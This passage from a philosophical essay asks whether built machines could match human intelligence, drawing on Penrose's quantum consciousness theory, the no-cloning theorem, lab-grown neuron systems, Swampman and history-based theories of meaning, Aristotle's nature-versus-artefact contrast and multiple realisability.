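where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *E*<sub>G</sub> is the gravitational energy involved in separating the two versions of the object. More mass means more energy and a faster collapse. A single electron could stay in superposition almost for ever, while a cat would collapse at once.

Hameroff suggested that the relevant superpositions occur in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells built from a protein called tubulin. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) gives two estimates of how many tubulins must be in superposition together. Penrose and Hameroff first set the collapse time *t* at 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second, which required about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> tubulins. A later version has collapses every ten-millionth of a second, which requires about 10<sup>15</sup> tubulins, or one ten-thousandth of those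 in the brain.

Penrose's argument also requires the outcome of a collapse to be non-computable, which is different from being random. A computer that flips coins can't solve any problem that is beyond ordinary computers in principle, because it can only guess. A non-computable process would give definite results according to a rule that no program could follow. No established theory describes such a process in the brain, so Penrose expects a future theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity to describe it.

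If he is right, digital computers lack something that brains have. But the missing ingredient is part of nature, and builders could use it as they use magnetism. Penrose agrees. In *The ascendancy of man*, an interview for Times Higher Education, Patel (1995) reports his view that anyone who fully mastered this behaviour could use it to make a "genuinely intelligent" machine, which need not be human or even biological. Penrose added that nobody knows how to do this and that computing won't achieve it. In Edge's *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, he says that consciousness is outside the physics we know now but still within the scope of physics.

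Penrose returned to the idea at a conference in Milan in 2018. According to the introduction to *Artificial Intelligence Versus Natural Intelligence* (Penrose, Severino and colleagues, 2022), he briefly raised the possibility of building a conscious device. Its builders would have to bring together elements of "protoconsciousness", the simple events from which he thinks consciousness arises, in conditions that allow the right kind of collapse.

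The computer scientist John McCarthy, a critic of Penrose, summed up the view in Penrose's books as the claim that nobody can construct artificial minds without new physics (*Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, 1995). This summary fits what Penrose told Patel. Penrose objects to one method of building minds but accepts that another could work, even with a different material. A mind might therefore be possible in something other than living tissue and still be impossible on a digital computer.

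### The evidence for quantum effects in neurons

Penrose's theory requires superpositions to survive in warm, wet tissue, where collisions with water and other molecules quickly destroy them, a process called decoherence. Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that superpositions in microtubules would last only about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds, a million times too short even for the later version of the theory. In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, Wiest (2025) objects that Tegmark assumed an unrealistically large separation between the superposed states and treated the brain as if it were in thermal equilibrium, although living tissue is not.

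The calculations have not converged. *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026) notes that estimates for the same proposal span twelve orders of magnitude because they depend on disputed microscopic details. *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media* (2026) drops Tegmark's assumption that the surroundings respond instantly and keep no trace of earlier interactions. This makes no practical difference for superpositions of whole neurons firing and not firing, which still vanish far too fast to matter. For microtubules, however, Tegmark's figure is no longer an upper limit if their surroundings respond slowly enough. This allows for quantum effects there but does not show that any exist.

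Most of the laboratory evidence concerns tryptophan, a component of tubulin that absorbs ultraviolet light. In microtubules outside the body, the absorbed energy travels about 6.6 nanometres from one tryptophan to another, which Ma and Wang think is hard to explain by classical hopping alone. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that two anaesthetics cut the distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. These distances are all shorter than one tubulin building block, and a computer model in *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026) found that realistic disorder breaks up quantum coherence over longer distances. Other experiments have found superradiance, in which many tryptophans emit light together. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes testing whether anaesthetics disrupt this effect in proportion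 to the dose, as the theory predicts.

Wiest's laboratory gave rats a drug that binds to microtubules, and the rats took significantly longer to lose consciousness under the anaesthetic isoflurane. This is good evidence that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia. It is much weaker evidence for quantum effects, because microtubules also help cells keep their shape and move materials internally.

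Rival quantum theories have no better experimental support. The physicist Matthew Fisher proposed that the brain stores quantum information in the spins of atomic nuclei. Some versions of his theory predict that calcium with a nuclear spin will affect consciousness differently from ordinary calcium, which has no nuclear spin. Researchers injected both kinds into the brains of anaesthetised mice and found no significant difference. Another group reported signs of quantum entanglement in brain scans of conscious people, but Ma and Wang found no independent replication.

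Even firm evidence of quantum effects in neurons wouldn't confirm Penrose's main claim. A digital computer can calculate the predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics, though often very slowly. His claim requires quantum collapses that follow a non-computable rule, and none of these experiments tested for one.

### What the no-cloning theorem rules out

Quantum mechanics might seem to threaten the reply in another way. According to the no-cloning theorem, no physical procedure can take a system in an arbitrary unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that state. If the details that matter in a brain are quantum, perhaps nobody can copy a brain.

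The proof takes a few lines. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a state written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Someone who measures it will find 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Suppose a copying machine works on the two simple states, so that it turns |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum processes are linear, which means that what the machine does to a combination is the same combination of what it does to the parts. So it turns α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into

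α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩.

But two proper copies would be in the state

α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.

These are the same only if α or β is zero. When 0 and 1 are equally likely, for example, two proper copies would give different results half the time, but the machine's two qubits always give the same result.

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, explores what this could mean for people. He doesn't think the brain is a quantum computer, and sees nothing that the idea would help explain. But he points out that the firing of a neuron might depend on microscopic events, and that a scanner can't measure the quantum details of those events without changing them. He imagines tiny robots that swarm through a brain and record it in ever finer detail. They can finish without harm if everything relevant to thought is much larger than the scale at which quantum limits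 apply, but otherwise they will alter what they are trying to record. Aaronson considers it an open question for neuroscience which of these is true.

He also speculates that some of the relevant quantum states might trace back to the beginning of the universe without having left any record that a scanner could read. He calls these states "freebits". If they affect decisions, nobody could predict even the probabilities of a person's choices, however advanced the technology.

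All of this concerns copies of a particular person. The theorem doesn't stop anyone from making a new mind of the same kind, because a new mind doesn't have to be in the same quantum state as an existing one. For example, parents make a human brain without measuring anybody else's, and no two brains have ever been in the same state. The theorem doesn't even rule out making the same state repeatedly, since, as Aaronson notes, someone who knows the procedure for preparing it can run that procedure again.

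In quantum teleportation, a sender measures a system in an unknown state, which destroys the state, and sends the results to a receiver. If the two already share entangled particles, the receiver can use the results to put a different system into exactly the original state. Teleporting a whole person is far beyond any foreseeable technology, but the laws of nature allow an unknown state to move into new matter as long as the old matter loses it. So the no-cloning theorem limits how many things can be in a state, and applies equally to things that are born and things that are built.

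Aaronson draws no general conclusion against machines and suggests no barrier to a digital computer passing Turing's conversational test. He thinks it might be possible to build a digital "mockup" of a given person that fooled the person's closest friends and relatives for decades, though its choices would eventually differ from the original's. He also insists that people who call the copying of minds a fantasy must explain what in physics makes it one.

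The objection to freebits that Aaronson finds most serious also shows how little they have to do with intelligence. Suppose a computer runs a program that converses as well as a person, and breaks ties between equally good options by consulting the movements of a gerbil in a box. The gerbil makes the computer's choices unpredictable. If someone disconnects the box, the choices become predictable, but the computer converses as well as before. Aaronson answers that in a brain, the source of unpredictability might not be so easy to separate from the thinking. Even if he is right, the two would be just as hard to separate in a brain that someone built from cells as in one that grew in a womb.

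Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano, a physicist, and Federico Faggin, who helped design the first commercial microprocessor, give quantum states a larger role in *Hard Problem and Free Will* (2020). They argue that nobody can share an experience, even in principle, whereas any information in a classical system can be read and so shared. They infer that experience must be quantum information, and that consciousness is an information system's experience of its own state. The inference to quantum information is open to doubt. Other people can't have my headache, but this may be because it is mine, not because of what carries the information.

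D'Ariano and Faggin's theory concerns consciousness, so it bears on intelligence only if intelligence requires consciousness. Both men contributed to the book from the Milan conference. According to its introduction, all the book's authors doubt that the usual programme of computer-based AI will ever produce an intelligent device. But D'Ariano and Faggin don't mention birth or biology in the theory's principles, and they describe their reasoning as independent of the "hardware" that supports the information. If a quantum system experiences its own state, a quantum system that someone built should too.

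*Quantum information theoretic approach to the mind-brain problem* (2020) uses the no-cloning theorem to argue that a self cannot be duplicated elsewhere. This may reassure anyone who worries about being replaced by a double, but it does not rule out a new artificial person with a self of their own.

### Machines made of living cells

Engineers can't assemble a brain molecule by molecule, but they can grow human neurons and connect them to electronics. Brett Kagan and colleagues described the best-known example in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (2022). They grew about 800,000 neurons, from mice or from human stem cells, on a chip covered with electrodes, and connected the chip to a simple version of *Pong*. Electrical pulses told the cells where the ball was, and their activity in certain regions moved the paddle.

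To train the cells to hit the ball, the researchers gave them different feedback for hits and misses. A hit produced a brief, regular pulse, and a miss produced four seconds of unpredictable stimulation. They hypothesized that neurons tend to change in ways that make their input more predictable. Rallies became longer within about five minutes of play. Cultures that received no feedback didn't improve in the same way.

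The cells still played badly, and in 2023 other neuroscientists published a protest against the word "sentience" in the title. The experiment does show that living neurons can adapt to a task as part of a device that people designed, but this is far from human intelligence. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly a hundred thousand times as many as the experiment used, in a structure that a flat layer of cells doesn't have.

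Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind the experiment, launched a commercial version called the CL1 in March 2025. It costs about $35,000, and its life-support system can keep human neurons alive for up to six months while customers send them signals through ordinary software. In early 2026, New Scientist reported that an independent programmer had used the company's technology to play the shooting game *Doom*, and that it performed better than random play but worse than a good human player. In systems like this, conventional software translates the game into pulses for the cells and translates the cells' pulses into moves, so it can be hard to tell how much of the skill comes from the cells.

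Other groups use organoids, small balls of tissue grown from stem cells. In *Brain organoid reservoir computing for artificial intelligence* (2023), Hongwei Cai and colleagues converted 240 recordings of eight men pronouncing Japanese vowels into electrical signals and sent them to an organoid. A conventional program then tried to identify the speaker from the organoid's response. After two days of training, accuracy was about 78%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The organoid's role was to transform the sounds into something easier for the program to classify.

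Organoids have also become more like parts of a nervous system. In 2025 a team at Stanford University led by Sergiu Pașca joined four kinds of organoid into a model of the pathway that carries sensations from the skin to the brain. The model contained nearly 4 million cells. When the researchers applied the chemical that makes chillies hot to the sensory end, activity spread along the pathway to the part that resembled cortex. Organoids usually stop growing at a few millimetres because they have no working blood vessels to feed the cells in the middle. This is a serious engineering problem, but no law of nature prevents a solution, since blood vessels already feed the cells deep inside brains.

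A critic could say that these devices get their abilities from life, because every neuron in them descends from a cell that nobody made. Work on synthetic cells has begun to weaken this objection. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States chemically synthesized a complete bacterial genome of about 1.1 million letters and put it into a cell of a related species, which then ran on the new genome. In 2016 they cut the genome down to 531,000 letters and 473 genes, and the cells still grew and divided. The researchers had built this working genome without knowing what 149 of its genes, about a third, did.

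In both cases the synthetic genome went into an existing cell, which supplied the membrane and the machinery for reading genes. Other laboratories start from non-living ingredients. They have made bubbles of fatty membrane that copy DNA, make proteins or divide, but by 2025 nobody had combined these functions in a cell that could feed itself, grow and reproduce over many generations. So far, neurons can be made only from living cells. A neuron is far more complicated than a minimal bacterium, and the human genome is nearly six thousand times as long as the synthetic genome from 2016.

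This limits what engineers can do but doesn't affect what is possible in principle. A device made of neurons can still be an artefact, just as a loaf of bread is an artefact although the baker used living yeast.

### Whether a built brain would still be a machine

Suppose someone solved the problem of blood supply and grew a full-sized human brain, connected it to cameras and robotic arms, and taught it until it could do any intellectual task people can do. Some people would call the result a machine, and others would call it a person in an unusual body.

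In Searle's broad sense, a machine is a physical system that can perform certain operations, so the grown brain would be a machine, as every person is. It would also be an artefact, because somebody made it on purpose. It would not be a machine in the everyday sense of something people design part by part, since the neurons would have made most of their own connections. But that sense is already out of date, because engineers don't choose the connection strengths in a language model either. They set up a training process that sets them.

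Denying that the grown brain is a machine doesn't help the argument from finitude. Its defenders claimed that created things can't equal people, and the grown brain is created, whatever people call it. If they answer that anything as intelligent as a person no longer counts as a machine, they are only reclassifying the counterexample, as a follower of Aquinas might reclassify a computer that God gave a soul.

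The Italian philosopher Emanuele Severino objected to the idea of producing a mind when he debated Penrose in Milan. According to the introduction to their book, he held that consciousness is fundamentally the appearing of the world as a whole. Anyone who produced it would have to stand outside everything that appears, and so would be unknown. He also thought that Western philosophy had long described people, like machines, as things that organise means to reach ends, so that by its own account natural intelligence is already artificial. His objection may count against anyone who claims to have produced the appearing of the whole world, but engineers who want a device that can do intellectual work are attempting less. If producing even a single mind were impossible for his reason, it is also hard to see how parents could do it.

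The reply is most secure for a grown brain and becomes less secure as the artefact becomes less like a person. The grown brain is also the least interesting case, since most people who ask about machines have digital computers in mind.

### What dualists reject, and what remains unproved about computers

Dualists who believe in an immaterial intellect reject line 1. If understanding is not the work of any bodily organ, a perfect copy of the body might lack it. Experiments on cells in a dish are unlikely to change their minds, since they already accept that the brain is necessary for human thought. The reply gives them no reason to reconsider either, because it assumes without argument that physical facts determine intelligence.

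Other critics of physicalism can accept more of the reply. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, defend a form of idealism, the view that experience is more fundamental than matter. They regard a living body that maintains itself as the necessary physical sign of a conscious subject, and conclude that AI is at best a functional mimic. They also object that substrate independence is a debatable philosophical hypothesis, not a scientific fact. That is a fair criticism of many arguments for conscious computers, but the reply from shared matter doesn't rely on substrate independence. A synthetic organism that maintained itself would seem to meet their requirement. And since the requirement is for consciousness, a mimic that didn't meet it could still match people at every intellectual task.

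The reply proves much less about digital computers than people often suppose, because a computer chip shares basic particles with a brain but has neither its materials nor its arrangement. Extending the reply to computers requires defending the assumptions behind Sutskever's remark that the brain is a biological computer, or showing that for intellectual work a simulation is as good as the real thing. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are better evidence of what digital computers can do, and this evidence doesn't depend on brains and chips sharing any matter.

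## Whether origin matters when the matter is the same

The identity of some things depends on where they came from. Catholic Insight's *What Have We Even Been Doing This Whole Time?* (2026) gives the example of a baseball signed by the player Pete Rose. If a machine duplicated the ball molecule for molecule, the second ball would carry only a copy of Rose's signature, because Rose never signed it, and no test of the ball itself could reveal this. In the reply from shared matter, intelligence is instead like urea, which is the same substance whether it comes from a liver or a flask.

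If origin helps determine whether something is a thought, as it does for a signature but not for urea, an artefact could match a person in every molecule and still lack the person's thoughts. This is the strongest argument that being created makes a difference even when the matter is the same, and it doesn't require a soul.

### Swampman

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, appears to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

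Davidson still thought there was a difference. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and he can't remember a house he has never been in. He doesn't even mean "house" when he makes the sound "house", because he never learned it in a setting that would give it a meaning. Davidson concluded that Swampman means nothing by his words and has no thoughts.

Almost everyone accepts the point about memory, but the conclusion about thoughts is much more controversial. It draws on an example from Putnam, who imagined a planet just like Earth except that a different liquid, which looks and behaves like water, fills its rivers and taps. A woman on Earth and her double on the other planet both say "Here's a glass of water", but they mean different things because each learned the word from the liquid around her. Since the two women are alike inside, the difference must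 come from what each has interacted with, and Swampman has not yet interacted with anything.

Davidson wrote that he was not suggesting that objects made by accident or by design can't think. In his view, Swampman simply needs time to acquire a history with the things around him.

### How a past could give a state its meaning

The American philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed more exact theories of how the past contributes to what a brain state represents. Their theories address the problem of how a brain state can misrepresent something. Suppose someone sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses this case against the simple idea that a brain state represents whatever causes it. If that were true, the state would mean "cat or crumpled paper", because both cause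 it, and the person would have made no mistake.

Biologists judge success and failure by function. A heart's function is to pump blood, even if it is too diseased to do so, because natural selection preserved hearts for their pumping. Hearts also thump, but selection didn't preserve them for that, so thumping isn't their function. If a brain state has the function of tracking cats, it fails when paper sets it off.

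Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it can acquire this function through learning. If an animal learns to act on an inner state because the state indicates food, indicating food becomes the state's function. Millikan looked at how the rest of the system uses the state. A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, including a lead pellet. Millikan holds that the frog's inner signal means food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when food was in front of them.

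Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so both theories imply that his states represent nothing. Millikan reached this conclusion three years before Davidson published his story, using an example of molecules that form a person's double by cosmic accident. Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, distinguishes the double's missing personal history, which concerned Davidson, from its missing evolutionary history, which concerned her more. She argues that without an evolutionary history, none of Swampman's organs works either properly or improperly, and thinking is no more his brain's function than serving as food.

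One could object that Swampman's thoughts are about whatever he is disposed to respond to, regardless of his past. He would respond to Davidson's wife as if she were his own. Millikan answers that he might also respond that way to her sister in the garden, or to a lookalike from Australia if he ever met one, and that a good enough disguise would stop him responding to the wife. Counting only the right responses requires saying which conditions are normal for him. For Davidson, one can look at the conditions in which he acquired his concepts, but Swampman has no past conditions to look at. Millikan admits that she is putting the burden of proof on her opponents, and she doesn't show that no rule based on present dispositions could work, though it is hard to think of one that isn't arbitrary.

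Many people still find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts. Dretske tried to weaken this intuition with another accident, in which a storm in a junkyard produces a replica of his old Toyota Tercel. The replica is identical except that its "fuel gauge" doesn't respond to the amount of fuel in its "tank". People want to call the gauge broken, but nobody designed it to do anything, so it hasn't failed at anything. Dretske thought people should correct their intuitions about Swampman in the same way. His example is persuasive about functions, but it supports his view of Swampman only if thoughts need functions, which is the point in dispute.

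The claim that Swampman has no thoughts is harder to accept if he is conscious. If he has the same sensations as Davidson, it will sometimes seem to him that he sees something red, and that already looks like a thought about something. On Dretske's theory, Swampman isn't conscious either, so this problem doesn't arise.

Physicalists can hold either that a thing's history matters to its mental properties or that it doesn't. Olson (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, formulates a principle that suits those who think it matters, namely that things with the same physical properties, surroundings and history have the same mental properties. Past events are physical facts too, so these physicalists can still argue that a machine made of the same matter could match human intelligence, if its builders can also give it a suitable history.

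### Machines with a history

Artefacts differ from Swampman because their structure is not a coincidence. If engineers copied Davidson, the copy would have its structure because Davidson had it, and he had it because of evolution and a lifetime of learning. Copying can preserve a function, though not a signature. Hearts, for example, have their function because organisms keep copying the genes for them. A brain grown from human cells is an even easier case, since it inherits human genes in the usual way and can then learn.

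A computer program has no such ancestors, but supporters of history-based theories rarely require evolution by natural selection. Dretske accepts learning, and Millikan's theory allows functions that come from the selection of ideas and practices in a culture. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that Swampman's states have no settled content when he first appears, but can acquire it once he has learned from feedback and developed stable patterns of success. Landau and Keren conclude that the lack of an evolutionary past need not be a decisive obstacle for language models either.

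Training gives a language model the relevant kind of history. An algorithm repeatedly changes the model's connection strengths, called weights, to reduce its errors. The final weights are there because of what they do, much as hearts are there because they pump blood. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) calls this a form of artificial selection, but notes that mutations are random, while training changes the weights in whichever direction reduces error. The difference seems harmless, since children learning to catch a ball don't rely on random mutation either.

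It is harder to say what training selects for. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next word or part of a word in a huge body of text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that this stage favours probable words. Probable words are often appropriate too, but their probability, not their appropriateness, drives the changes to the model. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) similarly expresses doubt that predicting missing words could give a model functions directed at particular things in the world.

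Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate this worry with a thought experiment. A superintelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages, and then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. It might write convincingly about coconuts without knowing that the word "coconut" refers to anything.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that language models can do better than this. They point out that most people have never come across enriched uranium either, and can think about it only because they heard of it from others. A model trained on human writing is connected to uranium in the same way. They also think a later stage of training supplies what pre-training lacks. People rank the model's answers, partly by whether they are true, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce answers they would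 rank highly. This gives the model the function of making true statements, so a false statement is a failure even if its words were probable.

However, people can reward only what they believe to be true, so this training may instead give the model the function of satisfying its judges. It is similarly unclear whether the frog's signal has the function of detecting food or of detecting small, dark, moving things, since its ancestors succeeded by snapping at things that were both. Some machines learn without human judges, such as AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself under rules that determined who won. If one of its internal states survived training because it tracked threats to the king, the case for saying that state has a function is at least as strong as it is for the frog's signal.

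Under the theory that counts most clearly against Swampman, being made by people doesn't by itself count against a machine. None of this proves that current models have thoughts. Landau and Keren stress that researchers would have to identify which internal states carry content and how the system uses them.

### Borrowed and original meaning

Critics can reply that a machine's functions come only from its makers. An encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only because people wrote it and can read it. Philosophers call this derived meaning. A state has original meaning if its meaning doesn't come from anyone's interpretation or purposes. Searle holds that people's thoughts have original meaning and that the symbols in a computer have only derived meaning. Millikan and Dretske must take this objection seriously because they want to explain how meaning first arises,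 so they can't rely on functions that depend on a designer's thoughts.

Dennett attacked the distinction with the example of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. When a quarter goes in, the coin detector enters a state that means, roughly, "here is a US quarter". Panama has minted quarter-balboas that put such detectors in the same state. In the United States, the detector makes a mistake if it accepts a quarter-balboa. If a drinks company chooses the same detector for use in Panama, with no internal changes, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake.

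Most philosophers would agree that the detector's meaning is derived. Dennett claimed, controversially, that human meaning is derived too. He imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect their hibernating body until 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots, and it may form plans its owner would have hated. Dennett argued that if the robot's meaning is merely derived because somebody designed it to serve a purpose, human meaning must also be derived, because natural selection designed people to preserve their genes.

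Nanay (2006), in *The biological plausibility of Dennett's position*, objects that this argument misunderstands how natural selection works. The two cases differ in an important way, because the robot's owner has thoughts about what the robot is for, whereas genes have no thoughts. Dennett accepted that natural selection involves no foresight and no representation. Since the process has no meaning of its own, people can't have derived theirs from it.

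This difference helps Searle argue that people have original meaning, but it also makes original meaning harder to deny to machines. If human meaning arose from a process without a mind, meaning doesn't have to come from a mind. A critic would then have to explain why a designer's involvement prevents a machine from having meaning of its own. Parents and teachers also shape children on purpose, and the children's thoughts are still their own.

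Dretske took a position between Searle's and Dennett's. He believed that an artefact couldn't have original meaning when it was created but could acquire it by learning. His view fits the difference between the coin detector and a trained network. An engineer decides what the detector's one important state is for. The engineers who train a network choose its goal but let training determine most of its internal states.

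*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) rejects the distinction between original and derived meaning for both brains and machines. It defines meaning as a finite structure that generates correct outputs across a whole domain. On this definition, Swampman would have meaningful states immediately, since he has the same structure as Davidson. But anyone who thinks meaning depends on history will reject the definition because of this implication.

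Searle denies that programs understand because he thinks minds depend on the causal powers of brains. That reason doesn't involve a brain's history, so he should accept that Swampman has thoughts.

| Case | Searle's view implies | History-based theories imply |
|---|---|---|
| Swampman on arrival | He has thoughts | He has none |
| Swampman after years of learning | He has thoughts | He could have them |
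| A trained computer program | Its program alone gives it none | It could have them |

Searle and those who think history matters disagree about most of these cases, but neither side decides any of them by whether somebody made the thing.

### Aristotle's bed

In an older view, a thing's origin is part of what it is. In the second book of his *Physics*, Aristotle distinguished things that exist by nature, such as animals and plants, from products of skill, such as beds and cloaks. A natural thing has a source of change and rest within itself, as an acorn has a tendency to become an oak. A bed falls when dropped, but only because it is made of wood. It has no tendency to do anything as a bed, and its form came from a carpenter.

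Aristotle borrowed an example from the earlier thinker Antiphon. If someone buried a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the result would be wood and not another bed, whereas people come from people.

In *AIs are not people*, Belrose (2026) draws a similar contrast between organisms, which grow and organise themselves, and computers, whose designs people impose from the top down. Belrose also argues that history distinguishes real things from fakes, such as banknotes from counterfeits, and concludes that programmable machines can't be conscious. But Belrose says the essay doesn't assume any limit on how intelligent AI might become.

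A simpler version of the idea is that AI is only a tool because people made it. In the Catholic Insight essay, an imagined critic of AI says that it is a tool and not a person, and that "We know because we made it." Making something for a purpose shows what its makers wanted from it, but not that it is nothing more than a tool. Farmers bred sheepdogs to herd sheep, but a sheepdog has a life of its own and can refuse to herd.

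Aristotle's contrast is better than this, because it concerns how a thing works and not just who made it. It applies more clearly to a bed, which gets its whole form from a carpenter, than to a network, whose detailed organisation develops during training. Still, people have to start the training, and a network doesn't grow or repair itself as a plant does, so present computers belong in the same class as the bed. We can infer little about their abilities from that, since a calculator can do arithmetic without growing.

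An organism assembled in a laboratory would be the hardest case for the contrast. Olson distinguishes artificially created biological intelligence, like Frankenstein's monster, from what people normally call artificial intelligence. Suppose chemists built a fertilised human egg entirely from non-living ingredients, which nobody can yet do, and it grew into an adult. The adult would have been created on purpose, but would grow, heal and move from within like anyone else.

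A person made by chemists would be a natural thing by Aristotle's test. The lack of parents needn't matter, since Aristotle believed that some animals, including eels, arise from mud without any. History-based theories would probably lead to the same answer if the chemists copied a human genome, because the person's organs would have inherited their functions and the person would learn words as other children do. Von Neumann's design for a machine that builds copies of itself also challenges Aristotle's contrast between natural things and artefacts, because it shows how one artefact could come from another.

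### What a duplicate could still do

Even if Davidson was right that Swampman has no thoughts, Swampman would not necessarily perform any worse. When he appears, he has the same causal powers as Davidson. Millikan accepts that examining Swampman could teach us things about Davidson, such as that he can play the piano and speaks French with an accent. She refuses to call Swampman mentally quick or slow only because those words compare an individual with its biological group. If Davidson would have solved a chess problem in four minutes, Swampman would also solve it in four minutes, given the same conditions.

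Some tasks, such as remembering an event, require a past by definition. Swampman can't remember Davidson's wedding, however accurately he describes it. But only Davidson could remember being the groom, and this doesn't make everyone else less intelligent. An artefact that had spent years among people would have its own past to remember.

Someone who thinks intelligence requires understanding could still say that Swampman isn't intelligent on his first day. That objection is about what his work means to him, and it doesn't make the work any worse. Origin matters for some things, such as a signature, which loses its value when people discover it was forged, but it doesn't affect whether a proof is valid.

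## The case that the material does not matter

Even if an artefact can match human intelligence, it might have to be made of the right material. A brain grown from human cells would show at most that some artefact could match people. A silicon computer contains no cells, so anyone who thinks it could match people too must accept substrate independence, the view that intelligence does not depend on a particular material.

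The weak form of the claim is that at least one material quite different from living tissue would work. The strong form is that any material would work if it had the right functional organisation.

Neither form alone is enough to include silicon. The weak form might hold for some alien chemistry but not for computer chips. The strong form covers silicon only if silicon can have the right organisation, and perhaps it can't. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that such a principle about consciousness is consistent with laws of nature that allow only neurons and similar cells to have the right organisation. The case for silicon therefore has to show both that organisation is what matters and that silicon can have it.

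How much the material matters also depends on how precisely one describes the thing. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, use the example of a corkscrew. People can make a corkscrew from many materials, but from far fewer if it must be a moulded plastic corkscrew of one particular shape. Even a loose description excludes some materials, since nobody can make a cup out of air. "Able to do every intellectual task people can do" is a loose description of a mind. Matching human intelligence doesn't require meeting a very tight one, such as "works exactly as a human brain does".

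### Pain in people and octopuses

In the mid-twentieth century, some philosophers held that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. Putnam's reply in the 1960s became the standard argument for substrate independence.

1. If pain is one kind of brain state, every creature in pain is in that brain state.
2. Creatures with very different brains, such as people and octopuses, can probably all feel pain.
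3. So pain is probably not one kind of brain state.

The general thesis is usually called multiple realisability (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Multiple Realizability*). A mental state is multiply realisable if many different physical states can each amount to having it.

Putnam's alternative was functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. A turnstile, for example, has two states. When it is locked, a push does nothing and a coin unlocks it. When it is unlocked, a push lets one person through and locks it again. "Locked" describes how the turnstile will respond, not what it is made of. A guard who follows the same rules at a gate has the same two states, stored in memory instead of in steel parts. Putnam thought that pain was this kind of state in a far more complicated system, where each change happens with some probability. He allowed that an immaterial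 soul could have the right states, so a functionalist doesn't have to be a physicalist.

An octopus's brain has a very different layout from a human brain, but it also consists of neurons. The octopus therefore suggests that different wiring can do the same job, but it does not show that different material can. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) describes another difficulty with the octopus example, raised by William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale. A loose description of pain fits both people and octopuses, but so does a loose description of their brains. A description detailed enough to distinguish their brains would probably distinguish their pain too.

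Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, suggest that philosophers find multiple realization obvious largely because they think of minds as computer programs, which run on many kinds of machine. But a process can resemble computing without being computing. One can describe digestion as a function that takes undigested food as input and gives digested food as output, and nobody infers from this that a stomach is a computer.

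Pober and Schwitzgebel assume that at least a thousand species capable of complex planning, communication and cooperation will have existed in the observable universe over its lifetime. That is about one per billion galaxies, whereas the median estimate in a survey of scientists was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy. They argue that these species probably don't all share our chemistry. In sulphuric acid, for example, life might use silicon alongside carbon in ways that it doesn't in water. They also argue that it would be a suspicious coincidence if only species with our chemistry were conscious.

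An argument about intelligence doesn't need that last step. If a species with a different chemistry has built radio transmitters, it has done the intellectual work required, whether or not it is conscious. But nobody has found such a species, so the argument depends on estimates, and it supports only the weak form. Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about computer chips. Pober would assume that today's chips can't support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can, while Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to exclude them because of their material.

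### Chess and billiards

Some activities clearly don't depend on a particular material. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, uses peg solitaire to explain why. In this game, a player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole and removes the peg it jumped. Only the pieces, the starting position and the legal moves matter, all of which the rules specify, and a peg is always definitely either in a hole or not. The game could therefore be played just as well with marbles, or with helicopters on a big enough board.

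Haugeland's more surprising example uses two baskets and thirty-three dominoes. Each domino corresponds to a hole on the solitaire board and is in the starting basket if that hole has a peg. A jump empties two holes and fills a third, so the matching move in the domino game switches each of the three corresponding dominoes to the other basket. Someone could play both games for years without noticing that they are the same.

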